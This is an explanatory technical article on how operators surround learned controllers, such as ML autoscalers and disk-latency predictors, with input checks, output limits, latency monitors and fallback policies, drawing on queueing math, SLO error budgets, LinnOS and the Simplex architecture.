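# Rule-based guardrails and fallbacks around learned controllers in production infrastructure

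## Learned controllers, service targets and slow requests

Software that manages the shared servers behind large online services has to make decisions continually: how many copies of a program should run, which disk should serve a read, which plan a database should follow to answer a query. Engineers have traditionally used fixed rules to make these decisions. A learned controller uses a trained model instead. Because a model can fail in ways nobody anticipated, operators often keep some fixed rules around it. A guardrail is one such rule. It checks the model's inputs, its outputs or the resulting service from outside the model, and acts when the check fails. Often it hands control to a fallback policy, the simple, deterministic policy that takes over when the operator switches off or ignores the learned controller.

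Much of the appeal of learned controllers is that they could save money. *LDOS*, an article written for the operating-systems society SIGOPS by a team from four American universities, blames rigid rules for overprovisioning that pushes utilization in shared clouds as low as 10%. Adoption varies by type of controller. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, still does not run services in production at scale after more than a decade of research. Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), however, both offer forecasting models to ordinary customers.

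### The control loop of an autoscaler

An autoscaler adjusts the number of servers, or of identical copies of a program ("replicas"), to match demand. It does so in a control loop: measure, decide, act, then start again. The autoscaler in Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across clusters of machines, shows how little a rule needs. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, every 15 seconds the controller averages a metric such as processor utilization over all replicas and computes

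$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{measured value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil$$

If ten replicas run at 90% utilization and the target is 60%, the controller raises the count to fifteen. By default it leaves the count alone when the ratio of utilization to target is within 10% of 1. It also goes no lower than the highest count it computed in the past five minutes, so a brief lull does not remove servers that will be needed a minute later.

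This rule reacts only after load has changed, and new servers take time to start. Google Cloud's *Scaling based on predictions* describes a learned alternative. A model forecasts load from up to three weeks of a server group's history and updates the forecast every few minutes, so the system can add machines before a predicted rise. The feature suits applications that take more than two minutes to start and whose load follows a daily or weekly cycle. AWS's equivalent, described in *How predictive scaling works*, uses up to 14 days of history to forecast the next 48 hours. The model makes part of the scaling decision, while the system still measures load and changes the number of servers as before.

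An engineer can work out from the Kubernetes formula what it will do at any load, including loads the service has never had, but predicting what the forecast will do requires knowing the history behind it. A model's accuracy depends on live inputs resembling its training data. Distribution shift is any change that breaks this resemblance, such as a news event, a new type of server or a software update. In *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, Gohil, Dev and colleagues found that one model's average error rose from 6.6% to 56% on a server type absent from its training data.

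Learned controllers can fail for reasons other than shift. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* that learned policies in operating systems do significantly better than the standard ones on average but can still behave arbitrarily badly in particular cases. One reason they give is that training minimizes a single number, the loss, and designers may be unable to express every bad system state in it. They also concede that hand-written rules fail. In current kernels, for example, bringing a page of memory into use can take hundreds of milliseconds. So the fair comparison for a learned controller is with the policy it replaced, including that policy's failures. A regression here means a case in which the controller does worse than that policy.

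A learned controller's measured advantage depends heavily on which existing rule it is compared with. Khilji and colleagues re-tested a published learned autoscaler whose measurements arrived ten seconds late. It beat the bare threshold rule bundled with its simulator by 965 cost units, but beat a rule with Kubernetes-style damping by only 23.

Both cloud products run the reactive rule alongside the forecast. At AWS, if the forecast calls for 8 servers and the rule for 10, then 10 run, and the forecast alone never removes a server. A forecast that is too low therefore leaves the customer about as well off as the rule alone would, and one that is too high wastes money. Google Cloud also lets live measurements override a lower prediction, though an unforeseen spike still overloads the group until new machines finish starting. This arrangement depends on extra servers being a safe error, and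 there is no equivalent safe error when choosing a disk or a query plan.

### Targets and error budgets

Calling something a regression requires saying what got worse. A service-level objective (SLO) is a numeric target for a service, such as answering 99.9% of requests within 250 ms over 30 days. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running reliable services, places the SLO in a control loop run by people as well as machines. They measure the service, compare it with the target, decide whether to act, and act if needed.

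Latency targets usually refer to percentiles. The 99th percentile, or p99, is the response time within which 99% of requests finish. Tail latency is the response time of the slowest requests, usually given as p99 or higher. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends setting more than one threshold, such as 90% of requests under 100 ms and 99% under 400 ms, because with only one, latencies elsewhere in the distribution can drift without breaching it.

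The error budget is the amount of failure an SLO permits over its period, or 100% minus the target. With a 99.9% target, the budget for 30 days is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes of complete failure, which matches the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. If traffic is steady, the same budget covers 7.2 hours in which 10% of requests fail, or three days in which 1% fail. Counting requests is often more sensible than counting minutes, since a service spread around the world is seldom entirely down. In Google's example, a service with a 99.9% target that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and an outage that fails 1,500 uses half the budget. When the SLO includes a time limit, a correct answer that arrives too late also counts as a failure.

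Google argues against aiming for 100% reliability because change is the leading cause of outages, so a service that was never allowed to fail could never be changed. Replacing a rule with a model is also a change, and the model's mistakes count against the same 43 minutes of allowed downtime as bad software releases and broken hardware.

### Why the slowest requests matter

In a service built from many parts, responses slower than the p99 latency can affect far more than one user in a hundred. Suppose a web page needs answers from 100 servers, and each server is slow 1% of the time. The page is fast only if all 100 answers are fast, which happens with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so 63% of pages are slow. Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google set out this calculation in *The Tail at Scale* (2013). They noted that with 2,000 servers, even one slow answer in 10,000 makes almost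 one page in five slow.

In a real Google service that spread each request over a very large number of servers, the measured p99 was 10 ms for one randomly chosen server and 140 ms for the full set of answers. Waiting for only the quickest 95% of answers would have reduced the p99 to 70 ms, so the slowest 5% accounted for half the delay.

The 63% figure assumes that servers are slow independently of one another. If all 100 slowed down at the same moments, only 1% of pages would be slow. Real systems fall somewhere between, so calling more servers still makes slow pages more common, and longer chains of calls make higher percentiles more important. *Tremulant* (2026), a study of platforms that run short functions on demand, argues for reporting p99.9 and p99.99, because even such rare slowdowns can affect a whole request when it consists of many function calls.

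Averages hide all of this. Take an old policy that always answers in 20 ms, and a learned one that answers 98.5% of requests in 15 ms and the other 1.5% in 200 ms. The learned policy's mean is

$$0.985 \times 15 + 0.015 \times 200 \approx 17.8 \text{ ms},$$

an improvement of 11%. Its p99 is 200 ms, ten times the old value. A dashboard showing p95 would also report good news, since p95 falls from 20 ms to 15 ms. Now put 100 of these answers behind each page, again assuming independence. About 78% of pages include at least one 200 ms answer, and the mean page time goes from 20 ms to roughly 159 ms. The controller that won on the average request loses badly on the average page.

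Whether this breaks an SLO depends on the time limit. Both policies comply with a limit of 250 ms per request. If the limit is 100 ms, 1.5% of requests under the learned policy exceed it, which is fifteen times what a 99.9% target allows and uses up a 30-day error budget in two days.

### Small capacity errors near saturation

In that example the slow requests were simply given. For an autoscaler they come mostly from queues, and queues punish small mistakes when servers are nearly full. The standard model is a single server with a waiting line, random arrivals at an average rate $\lambda$, and random service times that let the server complete $\mu$ requests a second on average. In his lecture notes, Jain (2015), in *Analysis of A Single Queue*, gives the mean response time as $1/(\mu-\lambda)$ and the p99 as $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ times the mean. For a server that can handle 100 requests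 a second,

$$\text{p99} \approx \frac{4.6}{100 - \lambda} \text{ seconds}.$$

This comes to 230 ms at 80 arrivals a second and 921 ms at 95. Load rises by less than a fifth, but tail latency quadruples because the denominator is the spare capacity, which falls from 20 to 5.

Suppose an autoscaler runs a group of these servers for a service that receives 1,600 requests a second and sends each request to a replica at random. Each replica then behaves like its own queue. The last two columns of the table apply the SLO of 99.9% of requests within 250 ms.

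| Replicas | Requests per second on each | p99 | Slower than 250 ms | Time to use up a 30-day error budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 69.6 | 151 ms | 0.05% | not used up |
| 20 | 80 | 230 ms | 0.67% | 4.5 days |
| 18 | 88.9 | 414 ms | 6.2% | 11.6 hours |
| 17 | 94.1 | 783 ms | 23% | 3.1 hours |
| 16 | 100 | grows without limit | | |

Starting from 20 replicas, adding three lowers the p99 by 79 ms, while removing three raises it by 553 ms. Because of this asymmetry, average error, the usual measure of a forecast, can be misleading. A model that picks 23 replicas half the time and 17 the other half has an average error of zero relative to 20, but the p99 over all its requests is about 665 ms, almost three times that of a steady 20. Below 16 replicas, the wait depends mainly on the start-up delay. With 15 running and two minutes until new replicas start, 12,000 requests queue up, and the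 next one waits eight seconds.

Brooker, an engineer at AWS, acknowledges in *Latency Sneaks Up On You* (2021) that real systems do not match this model, but still regards the steep climb near full utilization as common and worth watching for. Measurements support this view. *Meshlib* (2026) tested networking software for a benchmark application made of many small services. It reports that p99 latency rose sharply beyond 100 requests a second under every configuration, and links the rise to a saturated database. An autoscaler that added web servers at that point would probably have helped little. *PonyTail* (2026), a tool for finding out why some requests take unusually long to process, cut p99 processing time in several services by 10.7% to 46%. Their p99 latency, which includes waiting, improved by between 21% and a factor of five. The larger improvement in latency is what one would expect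 if queues were magnifying the effect of slow requests.

Brooker also prefers the mean for measuring efficiency. High percentiles move with load, so when an engineer makes the code faster, p99 improves and then worsens again as traffic grows or managers remove servers to save money. He keeps high percentiles as an early warning of overload. That seems right, and it matters for learned controllers because their selling point is higher utilization, which means deliberately moving servers toward the range where latency rises steeply with load. The mean can show whether the savings are real, but it indicates little about how close the service is to overload.

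### What training on an average reward leaves out

Penalizing slow requests in training may not prevent them, because the objective adds rewards together. Khilji and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If the reward is simply negative latency, the policy with the 200 ms tail scores −17.8 and the other scores −20, so training that works as intended selects the policy with the tail.

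Designers therefore usually add a penalty for missing the SLO. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version in a simulated autoscaler. In each 15-second step, the controller receives a penalty of 0.01 per replica, plus 1 if the service violates its SLO. The controller improves its expected score by removing a replica whenever this raises the chance of a violation in that step by less than one percentage point. But a 99.9% target, counted in steps, allows violations in only 0.1% of steps in total. A larger violation penalty lowers the one-point threshold, and a designer could tune it until the training workload meets the target, but a different workload would need a different penalty.

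Training can also produce a bad policy when the penalty for violations is set well. DDPG, one of the six algorithms that Zhang and colleagues tested, settled on a single replica in every run and had the lowest cost and the most violations on all six workloads. The reward doesn't explain this, because a step with one replica and a violation scores −1.01, while a step with ten replicas and no violation scores −0.10. The researchers mainly blame a mismatch between the algorithm's continuous outputs and the whole-number replica counts, and they say training may also have been too short.

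Khilji and colleagues argue that an SLO is a condition the system must hold, and they call the common practice of making it one term in a weighted sum a "category error". *Learning to Remember* (2026), for instance, gives SLO compliance a weight of 0.55 and divides the rest among processor efficiency, success rate and stability. The objection goes slightly too far, since an SLO with an error budget permits some failures, and a controller may reasonably use that budget where capacity is expensive. But it may not exceed the budget to save on servers. *BACC* (2026) treats the error budget as a constraint, minimizing the average number of replicas while keeping the share of violations over the whole period within the budget. Its controller tracks the remaining budget and takes fewer risks as violations run ahead of plan.

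Another option is to score the tail itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends reporting tail measures for latency-sensitive systems, among them the conditional value at risk,

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L \mid L \ge q_\rho(L)\,],$$

the mean latency $L$ of requests at or beyond the percentile $q_\rho$. At the 99th percentile the old policy scores 20 ms and the learned one 200 ms, so this measure ranks them the other way round from the mean. It needs far more data, however. Of 10,000 recorded requests only about ten lie beyond p99.9, and if the recording came from an ordinary fortnight, none of the ten may resemble the slow requests of an unusual one.

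## How rules are placed around a learned controller

When training cannot rule out bad decisions, operators can use guardrails at several points in the control loop to stop those decisions from reaching the servers or to undo them soon afterwards. An input check examines the measurements before the model uses them. Fixed limits correct the model's output before the system acts on it, and a monitor compares the resulting service quality with a target. If service misses the target for long enough, a fallback policy takes over and later returns control to the model.

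Suppose a learned autoscaler manages a service with 40 replicas, and the service's engineers have concluded from load tests that each replica can sustain 90 requests a second. The service now receives 3,000 requests a second, or 75 per replica. The model proposes cutting the replicas to 22, which would send about 136 requests a second to each.

### Checking the inputs

A proposal like this may come from a faulty measurement, so the loop first checks that the measurements are present, recent and within the range of the training data. If any check fails, it ignores the model for that round and either leaves the count unchanged or applies the fallback policy.

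Even a fixed formula needs such a check. When some replicas report no processor data, Kubernetes fills the gaps with pessimistic guesses. It assumes those replicas are exactly at the target if data from the others would lead to a cut, and idle if it would lead to growth. For example, if the target is 60%, eight of ten replicas report 30%, and two report nothing, ignoring the two would reduce the count to five. Counting them at 60% raises the average to 36%, which gives six replicas. If the autoscaler follows several metrics and cannot read one of them, it may still add replicas but will not remove any.

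These checks catch broken data more reliably than unusual data. A load of 3,000 requests a second may be normal at noon but unheard of at 4 a.m., and a check that tests the range of each input separately would accept it at either time. In the example, the inputs pass, and the model's proposal of 22 is then checked against the output limits.

### Limiting the output

Two limits apply to it. The first is a rate limit, which lets the autoscaler remove at most 10% of the replicas per minute. Ten percent of 40 is 4, so the count can fall no lower than 36. The second is a floor that depends on load: 3,000 requests at 90 per replica require 33.3 replicas, or 34 in whole numbers. The system takes the largest of the three values,

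$$\max(22,\ 36,\ 34) = 36,$$

and removes four replicas instead of eighteen.

If the model proposes 22 again a minute later, the rate limit now allows 32 and the floor holds the count at 34. Without the floor, the group would reach 22 in five cuts, about four minutes after the first. The rate limit only delays a persistent error, which is useful if somebody or something reacts during the delay. The floor limits how low the count can go, but it is only as accurate as the system's measurement of load. If the system missed half the requests, the floor would drop to 17.

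Operators usually set a ceiling too. This limits spending when a model overestimates load, but it also blocks scaling that a real surge requires. The minimum and maximum in Kubernetes are constants, so a minimum of ten replicas, chosen for quiet nights, would not have affected this decision.

Rate limits are often looser for growth than for cuts, which makes sense because a missing replica does much more harm than a spare one. By default, Kubernetes can double the number of replicas every 15 seconds. *KEP-853*, the Kubernetes design proposal for configurable limits, describes a service that may grow tenfold each minute, from 1 replica to 1,000 in three steps, while shrinking very gradually. By default, however, the autoscaler may remove every replica above the minimum in one step once the five-minute window has passed, and engineers who want a 10% limit must configure it themselves. Such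 a limit would do little harm when a cut is correct, since going from 40 replicas to 10 would take about ten minutes.

Clipping works here because 36 lies between the current count and the model's proposal. A choice between disks or between processors has no intermediate value, so a limit can only reject the choice and substitute another. Linux does this for processor schedulers, the programs that decide which task runs on which processor. *Extensible Scheduler Class*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how to load a custom scheduler, learned or not, into a running system. If the custom scheduler picks a processor that a task may not use, the kernel ignores the choice, picks another and adds one to a counter, but it accepts a permitted choice even if that choice is slow.

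### Watching the service and taking over

The count of 34 in the example is also within the rules but slow. Suppose each replica behaves like the single-server queue described earlier and completes an average of 100 requests a second. The table shows what happens to the service from the model's first proposal onward.

| Time | Replicas | Requests per second on each | p99 | Slower than 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
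| Before the cut | 40 | 75 | 184 ms | 0.2% |
| First minute | 36 | 83.3 | 276 ms | 1.6% |
| Second and third minutes | 34 | 88.2 | 391 ms | 5.3% |
| After the fallback policy restores capacity | 40 | 75 | 184 ms | 0.2% |

The engineers derived their floor from the number of requests a replica can sustain, without accounting for how long those requests would wait. Keeping p99 latency below 250 ms takes 37 replicas. The monitor compensates for this mistake by switching control to the fallback policy once p99 has stayed above 250 ms for three minutes. If that policy is the Kubernetes formula with a target of 75 requests a second per replica, it immediately sets the desired count to 40 replicas, though the new ones still need time to start.

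About 22,000 of the 540,000 requests that arrive in those three minutes take longer than 250 ms, compared with about 1,000 in a normal three minutes. With 22 replicas, almost all of the requests would take longer than 250 ms, because they would arrive faster than the servers could finish them. The output limits therefore prevent most of the slowdown, and the monitor ends the rest.

A shorter wait would have ended it sooner but would also let brief, harmless spikes trigger the fallback policy. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on applying operations research to autonomous AI systems, recommends choosing thresholds by explicitly trading off missed problems, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. It also suggests escalating in steps, by narrowing what the controller may do when a hard threshold is crossed, returning to a conservative policy if breaches persist, and requiring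 a person's approval for further action if a high-risk state is sustained. In the example, a ban on further cuts after the first bad minute would have kept the service at 36 replicas, with less than a third as many slow requests per minute as at 34.

Small regressions are harder to detect than large ones, and can do more harm as a result. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, simulated a monitor watching 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each. Halfway through each stream, the failure rate jumped from 2% to either 20% or 8%. When the monitor raised an alarm, the system switched to a fallback that failed 1% of the time. The monitor caught every jump to 20%, after 55 tasks on average, and the switch cut failures per stream from about 220 to 41. It caught only 45% of the jumps to 8%, after 490 tasks on average. These figures imply an average of about 84 failures per stream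 with the smaller jump, twice as many as with the larger one.

A p99 latency monitor also cannot identify the cause of a slowdown. If a saturated database is the cause, the fallback policy will take over from a model that was working correctly, and latency will stay high.

### Returning control, and switching off by hand

With 40 replicas running again, p99 drops back to 184 ms. If the monitor returned control as soon as latency fell below 250 ms, the model could propose 22 replicas again, and the service would alternate between the two policies every few minutes. Hysteresis prevents this by using different conditions for leaving and re-entering a mode. Here the model loses control after three bad minutes and regains it only after the fallback policy has run for 15 minutes.

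Keeping the fallback in control for 15 minutes makes the problem less frequent but does not solve it. If neither the model nor the load has changed, performance will still be bad for three minutes in every 18, or one sixth of the time. Good latency during the 15 minutes does not show that the model has recovered, because the model was not making the decisions. It would be more informative to keep running the model without acting on its output, and to return control only when its proposals meet the required minimum. An operator could also double the waiting time after each failure, or require a person to approve the third return of control to the model.

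People also need a way to intervene directly. In Kubernetes, an engineer can disable scaling in one direction, for example to stop the autoscaler from removing replicas while still letting it add them. The Linux kernel documentation gives a key combination that removes a custom scheduler and returns every task to the default one. The kernel does the same automatically when it detects an internal error or when a task that is ready to run stalls. During the handover, it runs all tasks under a simple temporary policy, with time slices of 5 milliseconds by default, so that the machine keeps working.

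According to the documentation, system integrity is maintained whatever the custom scheduler does. The scheduler can still degrade service, however. If it made every request 30% slower without stalling any task, it would trigger none of the automatic conditions, so someone would have to notice the slowdown and press the keys.

### A general scheme for operating systems

Engineers have mostly built such checks separately for each controller. Saxena and colleagues, whose May 2025 workshop paper discussed the failures of learned operating-system policies, propose a common way to write such checks. They list six properties a guardrail can check.

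| Property | What should hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1, in-distribution inputs | Live inputs resemble the training data | The range and quartiles of each input match those in training |
| P2, robustness | Similar inputs lead to similar outputs | Noise in network measurements does not cause large changes in sending rate |
| P3, output bounds | Outputs are legal | A memory allocation fits in the available memory |
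| P4, decision quality | Performance is good enough | A cache does better than it would by evicting items at random |
| P5, overhead | The model gains more time than it uses | Predictions take less time than they save |
| P6, fairness and liveness | The whole system still meets its general goals | No task that is ready to run waits more than 100 ms |

P1 concerns the model's inputs, P2 and P3 concern its outputs, and the rest concern the system's behavior. In the autoscaler example, the load floor is roughly a case of P3 and the p99 monitor a case of P4.

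P4 may be the hardest to check. In slides for the paper, Saxena and colleagues say that every ten seconds the model's performance should exceed the baseline's. But the baseline is not running, so nobody can measure its performance directly. For a cache, software can replay the same requests through another policy and count the hits. An autoscaler, however, changes the queues it later measures, so estimating what the old rule would have achieved requires a simulation or a separate group of servers. A fixed target such as 250 ms avoids this problem, but operators who check only that target could miss that the old policy would have achieved 100 ms.

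When a property fails, the guardrail can take one or more of four actions. "Report" records the inputs and the state of the system for later analysis. "Replace" swaps the model for a known policy. "Retrain" starts training on newer data, which happens offline and so does not fix the current problem. "Deprioritize" lowers the priority of some tasks or kills them to free resources, much as Linux kills programs when memory runs out. The researchers consider this last action drastic and would use it only when replacing the policy is not feasible. They also warn that a malicious program could trigger frequent retraining.

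An engineer writes each guardrail as a trigger, a condition and one or more actions. The trigger is either a timer or a call to a particular function in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the trigger is separate from the condition, the engineer can check a condition that takes a lot of computation less often without rewriting it. The framework is meant to compile the guardrail into a monitor inside the kernel. All guardrails share a small store of named values, because a condition such as "average page-fault latency over ten seconds is below 2 ms" depends on data from many parts of the kernel.

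Linux has monitors that check running code against a specification. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports that they respond to a violation either by logging a message or by halting the system. Neither response keeps a service running well. SOL, an earlier framework for learned agents in cloud servers, supports corrective actions, but Saxena and colleagues object that it ties checks to individual agents and requires developers to write much of the code. In their own scheme, several guardrails could trigger one another and make the system oscillate, which remains an open problem.

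### The LinnOS demonstration

To demonstrate the scheme, they applied it to a model that predicts slow disk reads. Flash drives do housekeeping in the background, which can delay reads. *LinnOS* (Hao, Toksoz and colleagues, 2020) uses a small neural network to predict whether each read will be fast or slow, based on the latencies of recent reads and the number still pending. The operating system sends a read to the drive if it is predicted to be fast. Otherwise, it immediately returns an error, and the application can try another drive that holds the same data. Each prediction takes 4 to 6 microseconds, and the model was right 87–97% of the time.

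LinnOS already contained a simple guardrail. When an application reaches the last copy of the data, the system sends the read regardless of the prediction, so a run of "slow" predictions cannot leave the application without an answer. The model can still make two kinds of mistake. A false revoke rejects a read that would have been fast, so the application has to try another drive. A false submit sends a read to a drive that turns out to be slow, causing the delay LinnOS was designed to avoid.

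The guardrail that Saxena and colleagues added limits false submits:

- **Trigger:** a timer, every second.
- **Condition:** the false-submit rate is at most 5%.
- **Action:** set a flag that disables the model, so that reads follow the default policy.

The result is a single graph of average read latency over time. Partway through, the false-submit rate exceeds 5% and the guardrail disables the model. From then on, average latency is lower than in a run of LinnOS without the guardrail.

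This shows that the mechanism can work and that disabling a failing model can help. But it is one trace, chosen to illustrate the idea, and the researchers call their experiments preliminary in their slides. The graph shows only a moving average, so it does not reveal what happened to the slowest reads. It does not include a run with the default policy throughout, so we can't tell whether using LinnOS was worthwhile. It also does not show how often the guardrail would disable a model that was working normally.

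That last omission matters because the 5% limit is close to the model's ordinary error rate. An accuracy of 87–97% means it misjudged 3–13% of reads, counting both kinds of mistake. On a difficult workload, false submits alone might exceed 5% even if the model still did better than the default. Checking every second also makes the measured rate noisy when a drive handles few reads. Suppose the true false-submit rate is 3% and the system recalculates the measured rate from scratch each second. At 100 reads a second, the measured rate exceeds 5% about 8% of the time, so the guardrail would disable a healthy model after about 12 seconds on average. At 10,000 reads a second, chance alone would almost never trigger it. The published rule also has no condition for turning the model back on, so one second above the limit would disable it until someone intervened.

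Later work from the group has not filled these gaps. The researchers belong to the Learning Directed Operating System project (LDOS), funded by the US National Science Foundation. In an article for SIGOPS, the team describes its aim as an operating system that runs on policies trained offline, checks whether they meet applications' needs, and retrains them when they do not. The plan includes runtime monitors, but the article cites only the 2025 workshop paper for them. Saxena's news page, which runs to December 2025, lists no later implementation of the guardrails, and none of the four recent publications on LDOS's home page in November 2026 is about them.

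The group has published results on making controllers more reliable during training. *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices* (2026) describes Galileo, which uses a queueing model to calculate statistical bounds on tail latency under a range of changed conditions. Two existing learned controllers use those bounds to choose safer actions. This could reduce how often a guardrail has to act but would not make it unnecessary. As Saxena and colleagues argued in 2025, any system model used for verification is only an approximation, so engineers still need to check the properties at run time.

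### Dividing the work permanently

Switching a model off requires a monitor that detects the problem in time. Some designs depend less on such a monitor because the simple policy never stops running. Orca, which Abbasloo, Yen and Chao presented in 2020, is a learned system for congestion control, which sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared network. Saxena and colleagues explain that a classic algorithm called Cubic, the default in Linux, makes the rapid adjustments, while a learned model corrects its behavior at longer intervals. Orca keeps much of Cubic's predictability this way and needs to run the model less often. *Autothrottle* (2022) divides the work similarly in services made of many parts. A learned controller sets processor targets, and a simple controller in each part tries to meet them.

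Applying the same idea to the autoscaler example, the model could choose the target load for the Kubernetes formula, anywhere from 50 to 75 requests a second per replica, instead of proposing a number of replicas. At 3,000 requests a second, the service would have 40 to 60 replicas, depending on the model's choice, and p99 would settle between 92 and 184 ms under the queueing model. If load jumped to 4,000, the formula would give 54 to 80 replicas at its next measurement, without waiting for the model. The fallback policy in the earlier design would act only after three bad minutes.

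Limiting the model to a range also reduces the possible gain. Even if 37 replicas were enough, the model could not choose that number, because the engineers excluded it when they set the range. Saxena and colleagues also object that Orca's arrangement depends closely on how congestion control works and does not carry over to other models. Autothrottle is some evidence that the general idea can carry over, but an engineer still has to find a setting that a model can adjust slowly while a simple rule makes the fast adjustments. There is no obvious way to divide the work like this for a model such as the one in LinnOS, which makes a separate decision about every read.

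## What a guardrail can and cannot guarantee in theory

Long before cloud operators did, aircraft and robotics engineers had to contain controllers they could not fully check. They developed a theory of when a guarded system stays within its limits regardless of the controller's output. Much of this theory also applies to servers, where start-up delays and queues play the role of momentum.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in a 2001 article. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted simple one, and a switch that hands control to the simple one while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program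 correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small trusted program stops it from adding, deleting or altering items and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list.

The output of this system is always correct, but the guarantee on speed is weaker. If the fast program is given one second and the slow one needs sixty, the worst case is about 61 seconds, slightly longer than running the slow program alone.

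Nobody can check whether a replica count is right the way they can check whether a list is sorted. Sha notes that commands to physical machines have the same problem. He proposes accepting a command of unknown quality only if the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. He cites the Boeing 777, whose main flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize.

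### The recoverable region

The set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe is the recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set $R$ that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s, \beta(s)) \in R,$$

where $s$ is the current state, $\beta(s)$ is what the simple controller does in that state, and $f$ gives the state that follows. Their example is a rover whose simple controller only brakes. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$ it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so with $a$ = 5 m/s² it needs 10 meters at 10 m/s and 40 meters at 20 m/s. A rover 15 meters from a wall is recoverable at the lower speed and doomed at the higher one, although it has not hit anything in either case.

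The switch therefore has to act before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which still satisfies the rule against hitting the wall. In practice the switch also needs a margin for its own reaction time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set this margin, by shrinking the region by the furthest the state could move in one time step and switching as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

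For an autoscaler, the time new replicas take to start corresponds to the braking distance. Suppose requests arrive at a steady rate $\lambda$, capacity has just dropped to $C < \lambda$, and the fallback policy orders new replicas immediately. They start after $d$ seconds. By then the service has answered $Cd$ requests, and the last of these arrived at time $Cd/\lambda$, so it waited

$$d - \frac{Cd}{\lambda} = d\left(1 - \frac{C}{\lambda}\right).$$

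If 3,000 requests arrive each second, capacity is 2,700 a second and new capacity takes two minutes to start, the longest wait is 12 seconds. This assumes that the new capacity exceeds the load. Keeping the longest wait under 250 ms would require a shortfall of no more than 0.2% of load, or about six requests a second.

In this example, almost any real shortage of capacity lies outside the recoverable region. A latency monitor can end the slowdown but cannot prevent it, however quickly it reacts. A guardrail can prevent it only by rejecting the cut in replicas before it takes effect, as the load-dependent floor did in the earlier example.

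Such a guarantee also requires knowing where the region ends. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this knowledge limits how well any switching rule can work. Engineers can calculate a safe region for systems with approximately linear dynamics. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's 2001 article, notes that operators of chemical plants often have no precise model and may need to find the region by experiment. Cloud services are probably more like chemical plants. An engineer can load-test a replica, but the result holds only for the software version and mix of requests in the test. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

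### What slow detection costs

Suppose the guardrails fail to stop a bad decision, and capacity falls to 2,700 requests a second while 3,000 arrive. The queue grows by 300 requests every second. The monitor takes three minutes to detect the problem, and new replicas take another two to start. After those five minutes, or 300 seconds, 300 × 300 = 90,000 requests are waiting. The fallback policy adds enough replicas to handle 3,600 requests a second, which leaves 600 a second to clear the queue, so that takes another 150 seconds.

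The whole episode lasts 7.5 minutes. Nearly every request in that time misses a 250 ms limit, because the queue becomes long enough to cause this within about two seconds and disappears only at the end. A monthly error budget of 43.2 minutes covers five such episodes. In general,

$$\text{episode} = (\text{detection} + \text{start-up}) \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{shortfall}}{\text{surplus afterwards}}\right),$$

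so with these figures each extra minute of detection adds a minute and a half of failure.

| Detection time | Longest queue | Longest wait | Length of episode | Episodes the budget covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36,000 | 12 s | 3 min | 14 |
| 1 min | 54,000 | 18 s | 4.5 min | 9 |
| 3 min | 90,000 | 30 s | 7.5 min | 5 |
| 10 min | 216,000 | 72 s | 18 min | 2 |

The fallback policy also has to restore more capacity than incoming traffic needs. At exactly 3,000 requests per second, the queue of 90,000 requests would never shrink, and at 3,100 it would take 15 minutes to clear. A policy that works well under normal conditions can therefore be a poor one for recovery.

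Most of the damage comes from answering requests in order after they are late. If the service could discard exactly the requests it could not answer in time, it would still answer 2,700 a second on time and fail the other 300. Over the five minutes before new replicas start, that is 90,000 failures instead of 1.35 million, and the budget would cover 86 episodes. A real service would do worse, since processing times cannot be known in advance and some clients retry failed requests. But rejecting requests early may help more than detecting the bad decision a minute sooner.

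### Blocking actions one at a time

In traditional Simplex, the simple controller takes over completely and, according to Phan and colleagues, permanently. A shield only blocks or replaces individual actions, leaving the learned controller in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces the controller's choice only if it is unsafe.

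Software constructs the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. A safety specification is a rule for which any violation becomes certain at a definite moment and can't be undone afterward. Examples are "the tank never holds less than one liter" and "once open, the valve stays open for at least three seconds". The software then treats control as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. The shield forbids any action that leads to a state from which the environment could force a violation. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it can still stop before the edge.

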